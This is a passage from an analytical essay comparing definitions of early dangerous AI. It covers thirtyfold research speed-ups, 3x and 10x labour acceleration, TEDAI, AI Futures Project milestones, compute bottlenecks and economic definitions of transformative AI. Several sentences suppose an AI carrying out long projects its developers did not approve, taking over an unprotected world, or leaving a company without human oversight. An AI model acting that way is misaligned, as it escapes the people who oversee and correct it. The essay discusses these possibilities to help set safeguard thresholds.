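| 1% | $1.29 million | Yes | Yes |
| 3.4% | $1.99 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | $3.9 million | No | Yes |
| 50% | $15.5 million | No | Yes |
| 80% | $24.2 million | No | Yes |

Dismissing the whole staff would not help much. It would reduce the cost to 30*s*, which is below 2 only if *s* is less than about 6.7 per cent. Some theoretical work might spend that little of its research budget on experiments, but a company that trains large models is very unlikely to.

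The monthly limit would be easier to meet if it covered only the staff and the cost of running the AI. The AI could then cost as much as the staff did. But the team would still have to get 30 times as many chips for its experiments, even if the limit didn't count their cost.

### Reaching the same result with fewer experiments

These figures assume that the faster team runs the same experiments as the slower one, but a good enough AI might not need all of them. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a report by the research group Forethought, suggests from interviews with AI researchers that AI could design experiments better, remove subtle bugs, stop runs early and test ideas at smaller scales. AI could also concentrate on improvements that do not need large experiments, such as better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it use tools and carry out long tasks.

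If savings like these reduced the computing power needed by a factor of *e*, the monthly bill would be (1 − *s*) + 30*s*/*e*. A team that spends half its budget on experiments could stay within the monthly limit if *e* were more than 10. For a team that spends 80 per cent, *e* would have to be more than about 13. So most AI companies could meet the monthly limit only if they got the same results with less than a tenth of the computing power and the AI's own labour were almost free.

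Whether such savings count depends on how one describes the fixed task. A team asked to find a cheaper training method has finished the same task sooner if it finds one with fewer experiments, but a team asked to run 40 particular experiments has much less to save. Greenblatt excludes the benefit of having better models to experiment on, but does not say how much freedom the team has to change its plan.

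One sceptical forum writer argues that research depends far more on computing power than on engineers' hours. On this view, progress comes from picking the right trick and applying it to a big enough model, and tricks that work on small models often fail on larger ones. The writer cites a claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that 95 per cent of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly, though that figure is better read as a rule of thumb than as a measurement. If small experiments are a poor guide to large ones, AI can't save much computing power by replacing large runs with small ones. It could still save computing power by choosing large runs well, and the writer thinks that picking the right trick is mainly a matter of research taste, or judgement about which ideas are worth trying.

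There is also a limit to how much a team can speed up a training run by adding chips, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. If a run takes at least two months however many chips the team has, a project that needs that run cannot finish in one month.

Making the experiments themselves faster might get around this. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms could progressively shorten experiments and training runs, so that a limited stock of chips would hold research back less and less. This gain would build up over time, so it would not show up in a week-long test, though a good deal of it might in a year-long one.

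In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) gives a more general model that applies to cancer treatments as well as software. AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A thirtyfold speed-up requires a large share of tasks, high productivity and weak bottlenecks. If the steps of a project have to happen one after another, an AI that did 90 per cent of the work instantly would make the project only ten times faster, because the other 10 per cent would still take as long as before. For a thirtyfold speed-up, everything the AI does not accelerate has to fit into a thirtieth of the original time. In the 30-month project, that leaves one month for all the meetings, approvals and slow training runs.

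The researchers that Forethought interviewed guessed that abundant AI labour would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster, and emphasized how uncertain they were. Greenblatt's middle guess is that progress at a company that has automated its research would be about 20 times faster for a few months or years. Greenblatt sees about a one in four chance that progress would be barely faster than before, if at all.

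Both guesses are below 30, but they concern the progress of AI as a whole, while the definition describes a single team. A company can give one team 30 times as many chips by taking them from other teams, but it can't do this for all its teams at once. It could therefore have an AI that makes any one team 30 times faster without being able to speed up its research as a whole by nearly as much.

### Why thirty

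Greenblatt gives no reason for choosing 30, and it may simply be a round number. People who make rough estimates in powers of ten often use 3 as the halfway point between 1 and 10, because 3 × 3 is almost 10, and likewise 30 between 10 and 100. In *Buck's Shortform*, Shlegeris recommends memorizing the products of 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 while pretending that 3 × 3 is exactly 10. His advice is about mental arithmetic, not Greenblatt's definition, so it is only a hint about how people in Greenblatt's circle choose numbers.

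There are still reasons to choose a speedup of 30 times over 5 or 100. If AI made research five times faster, the 30-month project would take six months. People could continue to do up to a fifth of the original work, perhaps including every decision about what to try next. The AI might then be an excellent programmer that could not carry out a long plan by itself. Such an AI would be very useful but not necessarily dangerous by default.

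If research goes 30 times faster, people have at most a month for everything they still do, so the AI has to choose experiments, interpret the results and recover from its own mistakes with very little help. An AI that can do all this could probably also carry out a long project that its developers had not approved, so a thirtyfold speed-up is some evidence of danger as well as usefulness.

At 100 times the speed, the project takes about nine days. Either the AI would have to manage with far fewer experiments than the best human researchers need, which begins to look wildly superhuman, or the team would need a hundred times as many chips. The monthly cost limit also becomes stricter as the required speed-up rises. With free AI labour, experiments can use almost 25 per cent of the original budget at a fivefold speed-up, but only about 1 per cent at a hundredfold speed-up.

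None of this gives much reason to choose 30 over 15 or 50. Thirty is also only a minimum, so a superintelligence could easily pass the test. The definition works for early dangerous AI only if it refers to the first systems that reach a thirtyfold speed-up and those systems are not already wildly superhuman.

AI could also become dangerous before it can speed up research thirtyfold. If an AI capable of a tenfold speed-up could take over an unprotected world, the threshold needs to be lower, because safeguards designed to start at thirtyfold would come too late. Greenblatt's later scheme of levels starts lower. It also measures the speed-up of labour separately, so that a shortage of chips does not make the AI seem less capable than it is.

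## Threefold and tenfold labour speed-ups, and AI that beats top experts

Greenblatt's later scheme, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, ranks AI systems by how much they speed up the people who do AI research. A "3x AI" accelerates AI R&D labour threefold, and a "10x AI" tenfold. Above them is top-human-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI), which beats top experts at virtually all remote work. The highest level is "very generally superhuman" AI, Greenblatt's name for wildly superhuman AI. Early dangerous AI has to be below that level, but Greenblatt does not say at which level the danger starts.

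### What counts as a threefold speed-up

An AI speeds up AI R&D labour by a factor of *Y* if it helps a company make more powerful AI as much as having all its employees run *Y* times faster would. If *Y* is 3, each employee would think, type and talk three times as fast, and so get through three days' work in one. Experiments would take as long as before, and the company would have no extra chips.

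The comparison is with a company whose staff can use only the AI systems that were public in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. The company with the new AI may spend as much on running it as it pays in salaries. If it has 1,000 employees who each earn $500,000 a year, it can spend up to $500 million a year on AI assistance. Some limit is needed because an AI might manage a task only with an absurd amount of computing power. Spending on experiments does not count towards this limit, which avoids the main ambiguity in Greenblatt's thirtyfold definition.

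Greenblatt also gives the staff a reasonable time, perhaps six months, to get used to the AI and use it widely. The developer is not allowed to train the AI further or find better ways to draw out its abilities during that time, so the result describes a single system. For simplicity, the measure leaves out hardware research.

As in the thirtyfold case, faster employees are worth more than extra ones. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate its own research, the benefit of extra coders grows roughly with the square root of their number, so having a hundred times as many coders helps about as much as making the original coders ten times faster. An AI company could therefore run AIs equivalent to a huge workforce and still get a fairly modest labour speed-up.

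### AI that makes its own training data

A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that the definition still made sense for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies train these models partly by having other AIs generate data and grade answers. If a company's employees worked twice as fast but couldn't use AI this way, they might be unable to build an equally good model on the same budget. In that case, the AI that generated the data was already worth more than doubling the employees' speed. The commenter thought this might be true of a model like OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was far from the kind of AI researcher Greenblatt had in mind.

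Greenblatt replied that the measure should cover only work that employees would otherwise do, or typically do. That would exclude the attempts at a task that a model makes and learns from in reinforcement learning, since no employee would have produced them by hand. Greenblatt admitted that this restriction made the definition less precise. An alternative was to count only research engineering, the work of building and running experiments. Researchers could measure that with trials comparing engineers with and without the AI.

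The commenter noted that the narrower definition could miss an AI that is mediocre at employees' usual work but extremely good at mass-producing practice tasks for training other AIs. It would count as less than a 2x AI, even though progress might speed up enormously. The commenter thought this unlikely in the short term and suggested a second test, under which an AI would also qualify if overall AI progress became more than 1.5 times faster. That test would cover this case, but it would also bring back the dependence on chips that Greenblatt was trying to avoid.

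### What Greenblatt expects at each level

Greenblatt's guesses about the levels date from the end of 2024. The task lengths in the table are the time a person would need for the longest tasks the AI could handle. Greenblatt put three question marks after each of the first two lengths.

| Level | How clever it seems | Task length | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | A junior engineer, in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires | 4 hours | About 1.6 times |
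| 10x AI | A median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic | 2 days | About 3.2 times |
| TEDAI | A top human expert | More than a year | Very unclear, perhaps 15 times |
| Very generally superhuman AI | No guess | No guess | No guess |

A 3x AI makes up for its ordinary cleverness with speed, persistence and vast knowledge. It helps partly by working closely with people, as a coding assistant does, and partly by doing longer tasks by itself and asking for help when stuck. A 10x AI has the same advantages but is still somewhat less reliable than a person. Human help no longer matters with TEDAI.

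The comparisons with employees soon became outdated. A later commenter on the post said that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, plausibly seemed as smart as a 60th-percentile junior hire at Google, so a 3x AI would have to be smarter than Greenblatt had described. How smart a model seems in conversation apparently doesn't reliably predict how much it speeds up research.

A 10x AI is the most natural candidate for early dangerous AI. It would be extremely useful, and a company could run many copies of an AI as able as its own engineers, which is the situation that worried Karnofsky. A 3x AI would be useful too, but it might make too many stupid mistakes to carry out a long plan against its developer. These are only judgements about likely abilities, since labour acceleration measures usefulness and does not directly measure whether an AI could take over.

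Greenblatt expected 3x AI to arrive more than a year before very generally superhuman AI, but was unsure how smoothly AI would move through the levels in between. Companies may also take time to adopt each system, which would make the levels even harder to tell apart.

### Why measure labour instead of task length or total progress

Many researchers describe an AI by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a person would take. Greenblatt was not confident that task length would matter most, and did not have a good sense of what an AI with a given horizon would be like to work with or how to measure horizons even in principle.

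Later work supports this caution. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of time horizon. Its paper *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) examines how the AI Futures Project used those measurements to forecast when AI would automate coding. One setting in the forecast controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last, and changing it could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. The author suspects time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine this setting, and thinks even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range of dates.

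The other obvious measure is how much faster AI progresses overall. Greenblatt objects that this depends on factors outside the AI, and that people disagree about them. Suppose two companies use the same model, but one has ten times as many chips for experiments. Its research may speed up much more, although the model is no cleverer or better at escaping, and people choosing safeguards want to know about the model. Labour acceleration still depends on the price of running the AI, but it removes the biggest outside influence.

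### From faster labour to faster progress

To estimate the effect on overall progress, Greenblatt assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from better software, such as algorithms and training methods. The other three fifths comes from using more computing power, and it continues at its old speed. If *Y* is the labour acceleration and *t* is the share of the gain that the compute bottleneck takes away, then:

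overall speed-up = 0.6 + 0.4 × [1 + (*Y* − 1)(1 − *t*)]

The part in square brackets is the speed of software progress. A 3x AI raises the staff's speed from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. If the bottleneck removes a quarter of that gain, 1.5 remains and software progresses 2.5 times as fast as before. The overall speed-up is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6.

| Loss to the compute bottleneck | Overall speed-up with 3x AI | Overall speed-up with 10x AI |
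|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 39% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Square-root rule | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Greenblatt's own estimates are 1.6 for 3x AI and 3.2 for 10x AI. The second figure implies a loss of about 39 per cent, because Greenblatt expects computing power to hold research back more as labour gets faster. He compares this to tax brackets, in which each extra slice of income is taxed at a higher rate. The gain from one to three times the original speed loses 25 per cent, so the gain from three to ten times must lose about 43 per cent to bring the total loss to 39 per cent.

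The last row of the table uses a different rule, which Greenblatt also calls a reasonable starting guess. It sets the speed of software progress to the square root of the labour acceleration. Software then progresses 1.7 times as fast with 3x AI and 3.2 times as fast with 10x AI, which makes overall progress about 1.3 and 1.9 times as fast. The two rules roughly agree about 3x AI but differ a lot about 10x AI, where a year's work would bring 3.2 years of overall progress under the earlier rule and 1.9 under this one.

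The gap is much larger for TEDAI. Greenblatt guesses that TEDAI might accelerate labour more than 30 times, and mentions other people's rough calculations that overall progress would be about 15 times faster. Under the formula, making progress 15 times faster requires labour to accelerate 36 times if there is no bottleneck, and about 58 times if the loss stays at 39 per cent. Under the square-root rule, labour would have to accelerate nearly 1,300 times. Whether TEDAI would lead quickly to superintelligence therefore depends heavily on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

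### Does a shortage of chips hold research back?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and a company with plenty of one can manage with less of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits what the company can do. The table shows how fast research would go if a company had much more labour but the same computing power. It uses a standard economic formula and assumes, for illustration, that labour and computing power start out equally important.

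| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

The middle row is the same as Greenblatt's square-root rule. If *t* never changes, Greenblatt's longer formula treats labour and computing power as perfect substitutes, so faster labour can always speed up research. The tax-bracket idea corrects for this, but Greenblatt gives no rates for the higher brackets.

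Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on staff, wages, chip rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using much more of it per employee, that would suggest that labour and computing power can easily substitute for each other. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that a shortage of chips need not stop AI labour from speeding up research.

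But the companies may have bought more chips because their largest models were growing, and an experiment on a nearly full-sized model needs more computing power when the model is bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore did a second analysis that counted how many of these large experiments a company could run. It estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

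Neither result is solid. There were only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio taken from a press estimate for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second analysis most, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The first analysis uses better data, but if it had described research correctly, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer so much.

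The two analyses differ over whether small experiments can replace large ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on this mixed. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might learn to do this better. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers use a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when they don't. On the limited data available, Chan, Winter and colleagues think better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration in which years of AI progress happen in months or less.

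Another obstacle to an explosion is that good ideas get harder to find, though the numbers on this obstacle are the most encouraging for those who expect an explosion. Chan and colleagues report a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill that estimated whether a growing AI workforce would find improvements fast enough to overcome it. The study's measure, *r*, has to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating once AI does all the research. The central estimates for three areas of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed that high, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

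In two of the three areas, though, the range of plausible values extended below 1. The calculation also assumes that chips do not hold research back, so it can't show that they won't. Chan and colleagues note that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so progress that more chips made possible may have been attributed to researchers.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used more recent numbers to ask whether AI was improving AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15 per cent for each point that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. A rough calculation from engineers' reports gave about 9 per cent, well below the threshold, but they say the figure has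 been rising. The shortfall could also have causes other than chips, such as AI systems not yet being good enough at choosing experiments. An AI could reach a 3x or 10x speed-up without crossing this threshold, because a one-time speed-up does not have to lead to further speed-ups.

Forecasters also disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked them whether, in the next few years, two years could bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20 per cent, and superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, gave 8 per cent. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18 per cent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

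In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt expected roughly four or five years of AI progress in the year after AI matches top experts at AI R&D. This fits Greenblatt's guess that automated research might go about 20 times faster, but only if the surge is short, because three months at that speed would bring five years of progress. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what such a year would involve. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, used roughly a thousandth of the computing power that Greenblatt estimated for Anthropic's recent Mythos model. To get from GPT-3 to Mythos in one year without more chips, researchers would have to find enough improvements to close that thousandfold gap.

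Patel also asked why, if labour matters so much, researchers did not get reasoning models to work years earlier. Greenblatt thought they might have done so with fewer bugs and better intuition about technical details. With plenty of computing power, a method can work at large scale even when somebody has set it up badly. A huge supply of AI labour with excellent intuition would make fewer of those mistakes. This is a plausible reason to expect labour to substitute for some computing power, but it is an interpretation of past research and cannot show how much.

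The evidence does not justify much confidence in either a strong or a weak bottleneck. We can classify a system as a 3x or 10x AI without settling this dispute, which matters more for how long such systems would remain the most capable ones available.

### What TEDAI has to beat, and at what price

TEDAI has to do better than top human experts at virtually every mental task that can be done remotely, finish at least twice as fast, and cost no more than five times as much. If an expert who charges $200 an hour takes eight hours to do a job, TEDAI would have to produce better work within four hours for at most $8,000.

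The experts in the comparison may use only the AI systems available by January 2023. Otherwise, an expert could hand the whole job to the AI, and the test would compare the AI with itself. The rule also avoids comparing the AI with future people whose abilities AI has greatly increased.

Greenblatt originally required TEDAI to cost half as much as the expert, then noticed that a capable enough AI could fail this requirement by changing prices, a problem the thirtyfold definition shares. Once AI did everything better, wages would fall and chip prices would rise until employers hardly cared whether they used AI or people. Allowing the AI to cost up to five times as much as the expert accounts for these changes. Greenblatt also mentions another solution, which is to keep the original rule but use the wages and chip prices that earlier trends would have predicted.

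The looser rule conflicts with Greenblatt's description of TEDAI as the point at which human mental labour is completely obsolete. As a commenter pointed out, people who can do a task for a fifth of the price are not obsolete. The same commenter raised the more serious problem that AI abilities are uneven, so an AI that beats experts even at its worst tasks will probably be far better than them at most others. A system may therefore be close to wildly superhuman, or already there, by the time it qualifies as TEDAI. That would make TEDAI a poor marker for the middle of the class of early dangerous AI, since it may lie at the upper edge of that class or beyond it.

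Some jobs also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how to run one particular chip factory. An AI might need a month of help from the engineers there before it could replace them. Taken literally, the definition would exclude such an AI even if it outperformed people at everything it had been able to learn. Greenblatt accepted this point and has since used the term for AI that an employer would prefer to any human expert, setting aside narrow experience of a specific job.

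Greenblatt later regretted leaving out one level, AI that can fully automate AI R&D. It probably comes before TEDAI, because an AI could do all of a company's research while still being poor at other tasks, such as those that depend on vision. TEDAI could not have any such weakness. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt expected full automation of AI R&D in about 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats people at every job in about 2033. But if full automation did arrive, Greenblatt would expect the second milestone within about a year.

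This extra level may be the most useful for studying early dangerous AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The company could then lose much of its human oversight, even if its AI were still worse than people at many other jobs.

### How the AI Futures Project uses these levels

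The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Its model does not use 3x and 10x AI as milestones. It has kept TEDAI, which it writes "TED-AI", and has put several other levels around it. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project defined them by what each AI could do if somebody dropped it into the present day:

| Milestone | What the AI could do | Limit on computing power |
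|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Do as much coding alone as an AI company's human coders could without AI | 5% of the company's supply |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the research judgement of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best | 1% of the supply, plus the coder's 5% |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its best and its median researcher | Same as above |
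| TED-AI | Automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources | Half of US computing power for AI, to do any tenth of those jobs at once |
| Artificial superintelligence | Do those jobs while exceeding the best human by twice the gap between the best human and a median professional | None stated |

The group's version of TED-AI is easier to reach than Greenblatt's because it only has to be at least as good as top experts and does not have to work twice as fast. It caps computing power at a share of the country's chips, which avoids the problem of changing wages and prices. A Superhuman AI Researcher is close to the level Greenblatt wished he had included.

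The model separates coding from research taste, which is the ability to choose good experiments. Automating coding speeds up research at first, but the company soon has more code than its computing power can test. After that, most of the gains come from better taste. In the December version, with Lifland's settings, improvements in taste alone led to ever-faster progress in 38 per cent of simulations. In the middle case, each doubling of the research speed-up took 20 per cent longer than the one before. The model also includes growth in computing power, so progress could continue even in simulations where taste alone was not enough to keep it accelerating.

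An update in August 2026 made very fast takeoffs slightly less likely in the model, which now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better methods. The AI Futures Project also changed how it forecasts the Automated Coder. It had relied on time horizon, a practice METR's note had criticized. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers, and also uses AI companies' revenue.

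Coding uplift is narrower than Greenblatt's labour acceleration. If staff spent half their time coding and AI made coding 20 times faster, their work as a whole would go only 1.9 times faster.

The simplest version of the new forecast assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that would take 21 months, until roughly May 2028. This is close to the group's earlier forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

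The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. They are much less sensitive to the uplift required for an Automated Coder than the old forecasts were to assumptions about time horizon. If the required uplift were 32, as the full model suggests, Kokotajlo's date would move by only three or four months. The doubling time matters more, since the date would move to early 2030 if each doubling took ten months instead of five.

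## Definitions by share of jobs, wages and output

An AI's effect on the speed of research matters most to the company that owns it, while everybody else is more likely to notice advanced AI through jobs, pay and prices. Several writers have defined the AI that matters by its role in the economy as a whole, though they often use "transformative" to mean different things. Some of their definitions concern what AI can do, and others concern what it has already done.

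### From transformative AI to drop-in workers

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained what Open Philanthropy meant by transformative AI. Roughly, it is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

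- It could do all the work of human scientists, without their help, in developing another technology that people later credit with causing such a transition.
- It could do, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

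Only the test of jobs and wages contains numbers. An AI can pass one half of this test and fail the other, because some jobs pay far more than others. If 30 per cent of the world's workers earned 60 per cent of its wages, an AI that could do all of their jobs and no others would pass on wages and fail on jobs. Karnofsky's definition requires an AI to pass only one half. The condition about cost excludes an AI that would need a supercomputer to replace a clerk.

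The date in the test matters because people move to new kinds of work. Most American workers farmed in 1800, and machines have since taken over most of what they did by hand. Those machines would pass a test based on the jobs of 1800 but not one based on today's jobs, because farming now employs less than 2 per cent of American workers. Without a fixed date, AI could keep taking over work and never reach the test's threshold of half, because people would keep moving to work it could not yet do.

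Karnofsky intended "transformative AI" to be a broad term, and it fits early dangerous AI badly. It has no upper limit, so it includes superintelligence. It also covers surveillance systems that could transform the world if a government used them but could not take power themselves. And a developer has to choose safeguards when it releases an AI, but nobody could tell then whether people would later credit the AI's inventions with a new industrial revolution.

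Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI is about effects on humanity, but the test of jobs and wages is about ability, since an AI that could do half the world's work would pass it even if no employer ever used it. Karnofsky acknowledges that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* contrasts the term with "superintelligence" and "AGI" because it refers to effects on humanity and not to specific abilities, which is true only of the rough definition.

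In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) still define transformative AI by its effects, but try to describe those effects more precisely. They note that consultants and governments already called AI transformative when they meant something much smaller than an industrial revolution, so they distinguish three levels of change. A technology can transform one important part of life, as nuclear weapons transformed war. It can spread through most of the economy, as electricity did. Or it can change the nature of civilization, as farming and industry did.

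At every level, the change has to be "practically irreversible", meaning that even a determined, knowledgeable and rich group could not undo it. Getting rid of electricity now, for example, would probably kill a great many people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. The criterion is useful to people who study risk because a permanent mistake is worse than a temporary one. But a change can be irreversible without being dangerous, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include the QWERTY keyboard among their examples of technologies that are hard to abandon.

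Their levels also depend on much more than the AI. Surveillance technology that already existed when they wrote could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, but they thought this would depend on politics. The same software could therefore be transformative in one country and not in another.

In a 2023 report on takeoff, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, used a scale instead of a single threshold. The scale is the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. If bookkeeping is worth twice as much to the economy as translation, automating bookkeeping adds twice as many percentage points. Davidson measured the length of takeoff as the time AI takes to go from 20 to 100 per cent.

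This kind of definition works well for tracking the whole economy, but it gives almost no weight to AI research. Suppose, in round numbers, that 10,000 people work at the leading AI companies and earn $1 million each, while the world's cognitive work is worth $25 trillion a year. An AI that could do all of their work and nothing else would cover only 0.04 per cent of the total, but it could start the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI.

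When discussing that danger in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson instead defined AGI as AI that could do all the cognitive work of researchers at AI companies, regardless of what else it could do. He thought such AI might make software progress ten times faster, though economists had warned him to expect bottlenecks.

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, defined transformative AI more narrowly than Karnofsky did. His definition requires AI that could be a drop-in replacement for people in every job that suits remote work, including AI R&D. A drop-in replacement can take over an existing job without the employer reorganizing the work around it.

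Bowman's definition requires AI to be able to do all remote jobs, so an AI that cannot do one of them does not meet it. Karnofsky's requires only about half of all work, but that half may have to include some physical labour. Fewer than half of the world's jobs can be done remotely, because so many people farm, build, cook and care for others. An AI could therefore meet Bowman's definition without being able to do most of the world's jobs, and a weaker AI with good robots could do most jobs without meeting Bowman's.

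Bowman's definition is the closest of the four to early dangerous AI. He writes about a stage at which the best systems are starting to meet his definition but are not yet dramatically superhuman in most fields. People can still loosely follow what these systems do, and careless deployment could be extraordinarily destructive. Greenblatt has criticized the security Bowman proposes for this stage. There is also a tension in Bowman's assumption that AI greatly speeds up research without automating it enough to cause an intelligence explosion. An AI that could replace any remote worker could also replace every AI researcher, and a company could run many copies. People would then stay in charge of the research only if chips were scarce or if they decided not to trust the AI with the work.

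### The work AI could do, the work it does and the income it earns

A forecast that AI will make up "half the economy" could refer to the share of work AI could do, the share it actually does, or the share of income people pay for its work. These shares can differ widely.

In this example, a country has an annual income of $10 trillion, of which $6 trillion is wages. AI could do tasks that account for 60 per cent of those wages, at a lower cost than people. Employers have so far given AI only a sixth of these tasks, or 10 per cent of all paid work. AI companies compete hard, so they charge only 5 per cent of what the same work used to cost in wages.

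| Quantity | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Work AI could do | Tasks costing $3.6 trillion in wages | 60% of wages |
| Work AI does | Tasks that used to cost $600 billion in wages | 10% of wages |
| Income paid for AI's work | $30 billion | 0.3% of national income |

This AI easily passes Karnofsky's test of wages, but somebody who looked only at AI companies' sales might think AI was a minor industry. The $570 billion that employers save becomes their own profit or lower prices for their customers, not revenue for the AI companies.

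AI's contribution to total output is another measure, and it depends on what happens to the workers AI replaces, even if AI's abilities stay the same. If those workers all find equally productive jobs, the country produces about $600 billion more than before, a rise of 6 per cent. If they all stay unemployed, output hardly changes, because AI is only doing the work they used to do.

AI's income could stay small even with full adoption. If employers handed over all the work that AI could do, at the same low price, they would pay AI companies $180 billion. That is 1.8 per cent of the country's original income, for work that used to earn more than a third of it. But if chips were so scarce that AI companies could charge as much as human workers, they would earn $600 billion even at the lower level of adoption. That is 20 times the figure in the table, with no improvement in the AI.

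Matthew Barnett asked what fraction of world output would be "attributable to AI" when early dangerous AI systems arrived. The answer depends on how AI's share is measured. In the example, it is 0.3 per cent if we count what people pay for AI, or about 6 per cent if we count the extra output.

### Why Greenblatt could not predict the effect on output

In a reply to Barnett in *Buck's Shortform*, Greenblatt gave the thirtyfold definition but was unsure how such AI would affect the economy. Greenblatt thought it might already have more than quadrupled world output; a fourfold increase would take about 47 years at 3 per cent annual growth. Or it might have raised output by less than 10 per cent, although investors would already be betting on a huge effect.

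The lower figure is possible because a company may have an excellent AI but too few chips to run it for everyone. On Karnofsky's assumptions, OpenAI's chips could have run 1.2 million copies in 2025. Working day and night, those copies would do as much as about 5 million full-time employees, which is only about 3 per cent of the American workforce. Most of the copies' customers and colleagues would still be working at human speed.

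The company would also need chips for its own experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that even AI researchers would use computing power that experiments need. If an AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, the company should run no copies of it and use the chips for testing instead. That argument assumes the company already has more ideas than it can test. If it does, it has even more reason not to rent chips to outside customers, because every rented chip is one fewer for research.

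The speed of AI progress also matters. If AI takes ten years to go from useful assistant to thirtyfold research tool, employers can adopt the weaker versions in the meantime, and output could grow a great deal along the way. If it takes one year, the thirtyfold system arrives in an economy much like today's. The low figure applies to when the AI first appears. Greenblatt expected a massive effect on output eventually, once people had adapted and the AI was in wide use. The supply of chips has also grown quickly since Greenblatt wrote.

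A definition based on world output would therefore classify the same AI differently depending on chips and timing. If the threshold were a doubling of output, Greenblatt's thirtyfold AI could be far above or far below it.

### The case for defining AI by its effects

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what AI can do in a laboratory is a poor guide to what it will do in the world. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades to do so. In their view, both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment. If they are right, people who study risk should pay less attention to an AI's test scores and more to where people use it and for what.

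Narayanan and Kapoor separate several steps that forecasts often merge: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and their use spreads through the economy. Each step has its own speed limit. They say their argument would hold even if the first step became arbitrarily fast.

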